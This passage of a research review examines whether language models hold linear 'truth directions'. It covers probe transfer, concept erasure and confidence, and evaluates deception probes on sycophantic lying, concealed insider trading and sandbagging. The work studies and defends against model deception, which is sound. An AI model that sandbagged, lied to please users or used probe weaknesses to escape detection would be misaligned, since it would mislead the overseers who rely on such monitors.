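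Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation problem mainly to weak models. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so even a very weak signal could pass. They also used only one layer per model. For the two 8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions in balance, so some of the failures may be due to the choice of layer.

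Bao and colleagues also checked that training the probes had not created the direction. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights.

### From statements to answers

A direction that represents truth should work on answers to questions as well as on statements. Bao and colleagues tested their statement-trained probes on trivia questions and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. Putting wrong worked examples into the MMLU prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer rather than to the accuracy of everything before it. Probes trained on simple statements generally did better on MMLU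 than probes trained on MMLU, which is strong evidence of convergent validity.

The practical benefit was modest. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that a probe classified as true. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. The probe kept 80.3% of all answers, which works out to about 93% of the correct ones and about 65% of the wrong ones.

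Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that probes often fail to transfer because their training data is too uniform. To show this failure, they trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama-2-7B-chat. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA and the same average on the other eight.

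They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds: factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means, compared with 65% for asking the model and 61% for using the probability it assigned to the answer. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. The difference of means reached 77% in Mistral-7B and 74% in Llama-2-13B-chat, where it beat asking the model by only about one point.

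When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, the accuracy of their logistic regression probe rose from 69% to 79%. Training only on other tasks had therefore given about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that the probe achieved with those examples. The gain from adding them varied by dataset. On XSum, a set of news summaries, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, probably because the probe learned cues specific to that dataset. These probes also combine readings from several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate, so the result is weaker evidence for a single direction in the residual stream.

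### Nearly orthogonal directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether an answer the model had just written was correct. Their seven datasets include general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematical word problems, and their main model is Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

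Probes transferred well among three datasets that test recall of general facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions exceeded 0.7. More similar pairs tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. "Orthogonal" in the title is a little strong, since a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart.

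Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation as possible. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared over 30%. The low overlap is weaker evidence than the failed transfers, because two probes can use different numbers to read the same property. When several numbers carry the same information, sparse training tends to keep one and drop the others somewhat arbitrarily.

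In a more informative experiment, Azizian and colleagues tested whether the direction for one task could be built from the directions for the other six. They used labelled examples from the seventh task to choose the best weighted sum of those six directions. This sum performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh task without that restriction, so at least part of what the unrestricted probe uses can't be built from the other six directions. A single probe trained on the other six datasets together also scored substantially lower than one trained on the target task.

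Orgad and colleagues reportedly found that, across a wide range of question-answering datasets, probes trained on one dataset failed on others. One response, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, is that models have both general and task-specific truth directions.

The optimistic and pessimistic papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues compare a probe's accuracy on new tasks with guessing and with asking the model, and count 70% as a success. Azizian and colleagues compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained on the target task, and count a large shortfall as a failure. By that standard, the ten-point loss for Liu and colleagues' logistic regression would also count against a universal direction. The probes were also trained on different properties. Bao and colleagues used the truth of statements, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the correctness of the model's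 own answers, and detecting that may depend on task-specific signs that a calculation or a memory has gone wrong.

### When the model has to compute the answer

Azizian and colleagues' mathematical datasets differ from the trivia questions in topic, format and how much work an answer takes. Poulis and colleagues varied the amount of work while keeping the topic the same. All their city statements are about which country a city is in. Some state one such fact, some negate one, some join two with "and", and some give a count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A parallel set of equations has one, two or three arithmetic operations.

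Probes trained on plain city statements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transferred well to negated and joined statements, but did much worse on statements about how many of five cities are in a named country. Training on the slightly harder two-city version of this counting task did not help. That probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. The two-city task may not involve counting, because the model can check whether both cities are in the named country. Performance dropped once the list had three cities and changed little with four or five.

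A probe trained on arithmetic with one operation worked better on statements about cities than on arithmetic with two operations. Trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined city statements, but it did much worse on equations with two operations. Even a probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three.

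These failures have different implications. In the five-city task, the score of 0.82 shows that the activation contains information about truth that the two-city probe misses, and this is evidence against one shared direction. With three operations, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. The model may not have worked out the answer by that token, in which case no truth direction could recover it. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so they can't say how often this happened. Harder statements in their data are also longer, which may explain part of the decline.

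### Prompts and conversations

Poulis and colleagues also compared statements presented alone with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions learned from the two formats were almost at right angles. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding the question also improved some transfers. For probes trained on single operations and tested on simple city statements, the average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

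Adding only the opening question changed the direction little. Most of the change occurred only when the prompt also ended with "Answer:". At that point the model is about to give a verdict, so a probe there may detect that verdict rather than an evaluation the model makes whenever it reads a statement. The verdict and the evaluation match whenever the model answers correctly.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found a similar dependence on how the text ends. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations and tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. Probes trained on the plain statements transferred quite well to conversations that ended with the true or false statement. When unrelated small talk followed the statement, transfer was very poor, even for probes trained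 on the short conversations. Bürger and colleagues' detector also transferred poorly to these conversations.

Adding a fixed request at the end to judge whether the conversation contained a lie greatly improved transfer to the longer conversations. A request to count letters also helped, though less. Some of the failure therefore came from differences in how the texts ended rather than from how the model represents truth. The requests slightly reduced transfer between the short formats. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also centred each dataset separately, so their results concern only the direction. A detector for single conversations would also need a cut-off suited to each format.

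### Agreement among deception probes

Researchers can also compare probes by checking whether they score the same texts similarly. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* with probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, similar to Zou and colleagues' honesty recipe. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies, and seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking or role-play. They then used every probe to score Gemma 2 9B's replies in ten deception datasets and grouped the probes whose scores correlated.

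The deception probes fell into four groups. The largest contained the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, whose correlations with each other averaged about 0.85. Two looser groups averaged 0.53 and 0.59, and the counterfeit probe formed its own group. The seven control probes formed a fifth group. This is some discriminant evidence, because probes trained on instructions to joke or play a role behaved differently from those trained on instructions to deceive.

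The high correlation in the largest group is limited convergent evidence because its probes used the same model, layer, training facts and procedure, and differed only in the instructions. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. The correlations also pool replies from all ten datasets, so two probes' scores could correlate partly because both probes score replies from one dataset higher than those from another.

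Agreement with the actual labels varied much more. A probe built from a generic honest–dishonest pair had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset whose prompts explicitly told the model to lie. On part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the same probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best of the 16 specialised probes scored 0.697, but that figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probe using results on the same dataset. However, in a separate test on synthetic data, probes matched to the kind of deception beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases.

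They also trained 2,000 probes while varying the instructions, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance (71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B), while the training facts explained only 2.5%. Changing the instructions is therefore a much harder test for these probes than changing the topic of the training facts.

### When both datasets share a confounder

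Even perfect transfer between datasets can't show that a probe measures truth, because the probe may detect something else that correlates with truth in both. Suppose that in two datasets, 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones sound familiar. A probe that detects only familiarity will have an AUROC of 0.9 on both. Testing it on more datasets with the same correlation wouldn't show whether it detects truth or familiarity. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 on a dataset where the two were unrelated, and to 0.1 on one where 10% of true statements and 90% of false ones sounded familiar.

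Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that makes no factual claims. Each passage ended with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, so the probes could learn only how probable the text was. The probes still accurately separated true from false statements in some datasets, including the Spanish translations, where the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability is 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where this correlation is negative, such as negated translations (−0.89). The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, unless the probe also succeeds on negated translations.

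Liu and colleagues' large collection of datasets may contain a confounder of this kind. Several of the datasets came with only correct answers, so GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote plausible wrong ones. A probe that detects text written by these models could therefore transfer between those datasets without detecting truth. Adding more datasets made the same way would not reveal the problem.

In an online discussion of *Truth is universal*, a reader raised a related objection to Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, asking whether it might be a combination of narrower features that could fail on text unlike the training data, such as French. One of the authors replied that they couldn't rule this out, but that the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and lies the model produced itself. Each of these tests rules out only the confounders whose relation to truth changed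 between the datasets.

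## Does failed transfer mean there is no general truth direction?

A probe trained on one dataset may learn a direction that mixes a general truth signal with signals that work only on that dataset. If the probe then fails on other datasets, the model may lack a general signal, or training may have failed to isolate it. The second happens with negation, where a probe trained on plain city statements can rank negated ones backwards even though the same activations contain a direction, t_G, that works for both.

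In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to other kinds of truth and lying, which they call domains. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in several and some that work in only one. If so, the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found between tasks is compatible with Liu and colleagues' success in training on many datasets at once.

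Transfer between pairs of datasets can't test this hypothesis, because the hypothesis allows transfer to either succeed or fail. Ying and colleagues therefore also trained probes on all domains together, compared the probes' directions, and erased some directions to see what was left.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The dataset contains true and false claims of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (such as facts about Frodo) and ethical. A language model wrote all but the ethical claims. It made the false versions in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that no single wording would mark a claim as false. Most of the claims appear as a model's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact."

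They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. The honest replies come from the same questions with a user who preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lies from the honest replies.

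In the expectation-inverted dataset, true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as the lies because they violate what the user expects.

Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. A probe trained on all domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data had missed it.

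The two failures mean different things. A perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted dataset because the labels are reversed, so a score of 0.55 shows that the probes track neither factual truth nor the expected answer there. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so they had learned something related to truth, but with the opposite sign.

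The sycophancy result is harder to reconcile with a general truth direction. In one version of the dataset, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The honest replies are therefore correct and the sycophantic ones wrong, so a direction for either truth or honesty should separate them, but the probes failed to do so. However, the replies have the form "I believe the best answer is (D)", so evaluating them requires matching a letter to an option earlier in the prompt, which the simple claims don't require.

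The joint probe can't be measuring factual truth alone, because it has to score a true sentence high after "Please tell me a fact" and low after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction for obedience could produce those scores, but it wouldn't explain the probe's success on sycophantic lying, where the model accepts the user's answer in both conditions. The probe may therefore measure a broader kind of honesty, or it may combine several properties.

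### Perpendicular directions that agree

Azizian and colleagues found low cosine similarities between probes for different tasks. Ying and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because it gives every dimension equal weight. The activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation is concentrated in fewer than 200. Differences between two probes in the thousands of dimensions where activations hardly vary can greatly lower their cosine similarity but have little effect on their scores.

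They therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights dimensions by how much the test activations vary along them:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, computed over true and false examples together. If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose that four invented activations vary a lot in their first dimension and little in their second. We score them along (1, 1) and (1, −1):

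| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| True | (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| False | (−1, 0.1) | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| False | (−1, −0.1) | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The two directions are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, yet both separate true from false perfectly. The two dimensions are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01, so the Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.98.

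In Ying and colleagues' data, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including some with excellent transfer, such as definitional to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99), and some with poor transfer, such as sycophancy to definitional truth (0.60). Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth differently in different tasks.

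The close fit between the Mahalanobis cosine and transfer explains less than it may seem to. The cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the test domain and is almost perfect there, so its scores closely follow the labels. A probe that correlates with it must also correlate with the labels, which is nearly the same as transferring well. The measure corrects a misleading comparison, but it doesn't show why some domains share a direction and others don't.

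### Erasing truth directions

Another way to look for several directions is to remove one and check whether a new probe can still find truth. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's direction, so that the probe gives every example the same score.
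3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The method must repeat because removing one direction often leaves others that still predict the label. In one experiment on word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

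Ying and colleagues used a two-stage version. They first removed the directions of probes trained on all domains together, then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. This removed more than a dozen directions in total, although the paper gives inconsistent counts. They then ran the procedure on each domain separately.

The first five directions from the joint training were accurate in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, one of three existing honesty benchmarks in the study. After the shared directions were removed, probes could still separate true from false within a domain, but most of the new directions were close to chance in the other domains.

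This is evidence for both ends of the spectrum, but finding five perpendicular directions doesn't mean that the model represents truth five times. In the earlier example with four cities, truth lies along (1, 0) and being a capital along (1, 1). Logistic regression finds (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves every activation along (1, 1), which still predicts truth with an AUROC of 0.75. The method would then return (1, 1), the axis for capitals, as a second "truth direction".

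A direction that separates true from false in only one domain could represent a kind of truth specific to that domain, or it could reflect an accident of one dataset. Steering along most of these narrow directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, so at least some of them affect the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that they represent truth.

To look for directions of intermediate generality, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) gives the formula

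r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is an activation and μ is the average activation. Reading from right to left, the formula works as follows:

1. Subtract the average and apply W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part correlated with the label.
3. Apply W⁺ to undo the rescaling, and subtract the result from the original activation.

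For the four cities, this means taking the dot product of each centred activation with (1, −1) and subtracting that multiple of (1, 0). Tokyo, at (3, 2), has a dot product of 1 and moves to (2, 2). Hanoi, at (1, 2), has a dot product of −1 and also moves to (2, 2). Toronto and Chicago both move to (−2, −2). The erasure removes all information about truth but keeps the difference between capitals and other cities, whereas two rounds of nullspace projection would have removed both.

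After the erasure, the true and false activations have the same average. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that with only two labels, erasing one direction in the whitened space is enough to make the averages equal. That paper also points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If three true statements score 1, 1 and −2 and three false ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67.

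Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained all the probes. AUROC on the erased type fell to about 0.5, while probes trained on the other types remained almost perfect on their own domains. But when transferred, a probe might still work well in some domains and fail completely in others where it had worked before. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type.

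Ying and colleagues summarised these changes by fitting a model in which each set of domains can share its own truth directions. The fit assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to directions shared by all domains or used by only one. This result is inferred indirectly from the probes' scores and assumes that the contributions from separate sets of directions are additive.

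### Sycophancy before and after post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then turn it into a chat assistant through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared both versions of several models and found that sycophantic lying was closer to the other domains in the base models than in the chat models.

In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The directions for sycophancy were also less similar to those for the other truth types in the chat versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, this loss of similarity appeared only when Ying and colleagues used much stronger regularisation, which penalises large probe weights.

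They suggest that this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training changes many things at once and they didn't test whether restoring the old geometry would reduce sycophancy. But the comparison does show that how well a truth probe transfers depends partly on how the model was trained, not only on how different the domains are.

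### A general direction or a patchwork?

A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed even if they share no truth direction, because it can add up several narrower directions. The table shows two imaginary models, each with three domains. It lists the activation for true statements in each domain, and false statements have the negative of that activation.

| | Model with a shared direction | Model with a patchwork |
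|---|---|---|
| True statements in domain A | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| True statements in domain B | (1, −2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| True statements in domain C | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) |
| AUROC on B after training on A | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC on A and B after training on both | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC on C after training on A and B | 1 | 0.5 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on A and B points along (1, 0, 0) in the model with a shared direction and along (1, 1, 0) in the patchwork. Both probes are perfectly accurate on A and B, so only domain C, which neither was trained on, distinguishes them.

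Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction could be such a sum, and suggest this as a possible reason it steers the model poorly. They also describe the directions as a patchwork when they analyze the erasure results. But a direction shared by six domains is more general than one used by a single domain, so the real structure may lie between the two imaginary models.

Success on a held-out domain after joint training adds little evidence for a general truth direction if probes trained on single domains already succeed there. Those probes fail on sycophantic lying, which makes it an informative domain to hold out. Probes trained on four other truth types reach an AUROC of 0.62 on it. This favours a patchwork of separate directions, but the four types are similar and may not have been varied enough to isolate a shared direction. A better test would train on everything except sycophantic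 lying, including the expectation-inverted dataset and the honesty benchmarks, then test on sycophantic lying. Repeating this with each of the other difficult domains held out would show whether the result was specific to sycophancy.

Ying and colleagues do not make clear whether their joint training included the three honesty benchmarks. If it did not, good results on those benchmarks would be some evidence of a general direction, but weaker evidence than good results on sycophancy, because some probes trained on a single truth type already transferred to the benchmarks.

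The held-out domain should also differ in more than its topic. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template, and the paper recommends a stricter test on a format of deception left out of training. The held-out domain should also separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes test sets where true answers are the less likely ones, contradict the belief of a character the model is playing, or violate an instruction.

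Evidence on deception also leans towards several narrower directions rather than one general one. Natarajan and colleagues found that their generic honesty probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset with hindsight raised it to 0.797. Probes trained directly on the individual datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained a strong signal that the transferred probes mostly missed. But they did not train a probe on all ten datasets together and test it on another, so their results don't rule out a shared direction.

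### Finding the part that transfers

If a probe mixes general and narrow directions, removing the narrow ones should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on deception in role-play, then tested them on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

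Yoo and Skapars described each activation by its position along 100 principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the role-play activations varied most. A search then started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data, used the target labels only to choose components, and measured the probe's performance on target examples that the search had not used.

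The search needed only 8 to 15 components. AUROC rose from 0.706 for the ordinary probe to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Both results were close to those of probes trained on the target data. The role-play data therefore contained enough information for good transfer, but ordinary training combined that information with components that did not transfer. Selecting the components the ordinary probe relied on most gave no improvement.

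This is evidence that failed transfer can come from the probe's training rather than from the model. It is weaker evidence for one general direction, because the search chose a different set of components for each target, and only five appeared in more than one set.

Someone building a detector for a new kind of deception can't use target labels to choose its components. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe what distinguished the role-play examples at the two ends of each component, and to rate how likely the distinction was to generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. This raised AUROC on the insider-trading dataset to 0.881, achieving 78% of the search's improvement. On sandbagging, it raised AUROC to only 0.662, achieving 25% of the search's improvement. They tested one model and one training dataset, and did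 not check whether the components affect what the model writes.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Even a direction that worked in every domain might not capture everything a model represents about truth, since statements about invented things have their own signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes to detect it. Each probe separates one kind of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two, and they combined the three scores into probabilities.

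Their probes also use every token in a sentence instead of only the last, and learn which tokens carry the signal. "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until a country follows, so the method looks for evidence of truth in the country's name. Across three topics (city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions), the combined probe transferred better than ordinary two-class probes. Part of that advantage comes from scoring the probes on statements about invented things, which two-class probes often got wrong even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let them abstain.

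They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. The two directions had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means they lie on a single axis and 2 means they are perpendicular. They took this as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically.

The way the probes were trained could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true, false and "neither" statements form the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions that separate each corner from the average of the other two are then 120 degrees apart, and any two of them have an effective rank of 1.93 by the usual definition. Yet true and false statements would still differ along a single axis. The result supports a distinct position for "neither", but it is not separate evidence that truth and falsehood need different axes.

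The "neither" signal may also reflect unfamiliar words. The dataset uses made-up names, such as "Staakess", so a probe could learn to detect strange names rather than the model's lack of a belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are only a substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge. A better test would use real but obscure facts, or facts from after the model's training, and compare them with familiar facts whose names look equally unusual.

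### A sentence about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can capture truth completely, however good its training data. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) states the theorem in general form, which is that a consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system can't contain a truth predicate that applies to all of its own sentences.

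Jansma's example is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe classifies the sentence as false, the sentence is true, and if it classifies the sentence as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on the probe being linear, so a more complex classifier would have the same problem.

To try this out, Jansma trained a simple probe on 120 sentences using activations from Qwen3.5-4B. It was 94% accurate on 36 other sentences, but its scores for sentences like the one above were erratic. It classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone does not explain the erratic scores. The experiment only illustrates the argument, which holds whatever scores a particular probe gives.

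Replacing "true" and "false" with a score between 0 and 1 solves some cases. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, its score must also be 1 − x, which works if x is 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" brings the problem back. A score below 0.5 would make the sentence fully true, which requires a score of 1, and a score of 0.5 or more would make it fully false, which requires a score of 0.

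The argument applies only to sentences whose truth depends, directly or through other sentences, on how the probe classifies them. It doesn't affect "Tokyo is in Japan", which is true whatever score the probe gives it. *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) similarly argues that truth seems unproblematic for a restricted class of statements that already have a clear meaning, and that problems arise when sentences refer to truth itself. A general truth direction could therefore cover geography, arithmetic, fiction and ordinary lies.

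The argument also doesn't rule out a perfect probe for what a model believes. If such a probe classifies Jansma's sentence as "not believed", the sentence is true and the model doesn't believe it, which is not a contradiction.

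## Is the direction the model's confidence in its answer?

Language models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers could succeed by measuring confidence alone. "Confidence" can mean at least four things, and a direction may track only one of them.

### Four meanings of confidence

Suppose a model has only four possible replies when someone asks for the capital of Australia, with these invented probabilities:

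| Reply | Probability | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.40 | Sydney |
| Canberra | 0.30 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | 0.15 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra. | 0.15 | Canberra |

A token probability is the probability the model assigns to one particular next token. Sydney ranks first by this measure because "Sydney" is the most likely first token of the reply. Answer mass is the total probability of all replies that give the same answer, which is 0.60 for Canberra and 0.40 for Sydney. The model would therefore answer correctly more often than not, even though its single most likely reply is wrong.

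A model's stated confidence is what it reports when asked how sure it is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found that stated confidence depends heavily on how the question is asked. The study asked five Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The rank correlations between pairs of these formats were only −0.07, 0.13 and 0.25. Most of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, but the models chose to pass in 27% of those cases.

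Philosophers use "credence" to mean how strongly someone believes a whole proposition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities are for the next token, usually a word or part of one, so they need further interpretation before they can count as credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that current techniques may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

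Answer mass is closer to a credence than a token probability is, because it doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. But it still measures what the model would write, which can differ from what the model believes.

### The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that answer mass explains why probes and steering vectors for correctness work, and also those for safety and social bias. They call the set of all replies that give the same answer a basin. The mass of answer a to question q is

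m(a) = Σ P(y | q), summed over every reply y that gives the answer a

They also define the concentration of a model's answers as Σ m(a)², summed over the possible answers. This is the chance that two independent replies give the same answer. In the example it is 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52, and it would be 0.98 if one of the two answers had a mass of 0.99.

The hypothesis predicts two directions, each shared across questions:

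- **Before the answer**, at the last token of the prompt, activations lie further along one direction when the model's answers are more concentrated.
- **After the answer**, at its last token, activations lie further along another direction when that answer has more mass than its alternatives.

Neither prediction refers to truth. A model that almost always answers "Sydney" has the same concentration as one that almost always answers "Canberra".

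Yu and colleagues estimated mass in two ways. For the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they sampled many solutions to each problem and counted how often each final answer appeared. For multiple-choice questions, they varied which letter labeled each option and averaged the model's preferences. Most of their experiments use the second method, which measures mass only among the listed options.

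The first prediction was tested with probes in four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The data came from GSM8K, BBQ (a test of social bias) and SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety). Given two new questions, the probes identified the one with more concentrated answers 63 to 78% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

The wording of the question may account for part of this result. Ghosh and colleagues also trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. At the first layer where the probes became informative, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probes in 9 of 11 tests of factual recall. The probes beat the classifier in all 11 tests at their best layers, but choosing the best layer afterwards favours the probes. On GSM8K, the probes won all four comparisons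 even at the first informative layer, which is stronger evidence that they detect more than the question's wording.

### Probes trained where correctness and mass disagree

To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to score correct answers above wrong ones. They trained the Align probes on pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and the Conflict probes on pairs in which it had much less. If correctness alone determined the direction, the two kinds of probe should do about equally well on new questions.

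Yu and colleagues compared the Align and Conflict probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of four models and three multiple-choice datasets, the Align probes beat the baseline and the Conflict probes fell below it. Falling below the baseline isn't necessarily a reversal, because a probe can do so and still beat guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, the baseline scored 50 to 65%, while guessing would score 25%.

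The GSM8K result is less favourable to the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for each problem. In the Align training pairs, the correct answer appeared in 108 of the 128 samples on average and the wrong one in 1. In the Conflict pairs, the correct answer appeared in 26 on average and the wrong one in 102. Each probe then chose one sampled solution for each of 188 new problems. The Align probe chose correctly 78.7% of the time and the Conflict probe 70.7%.

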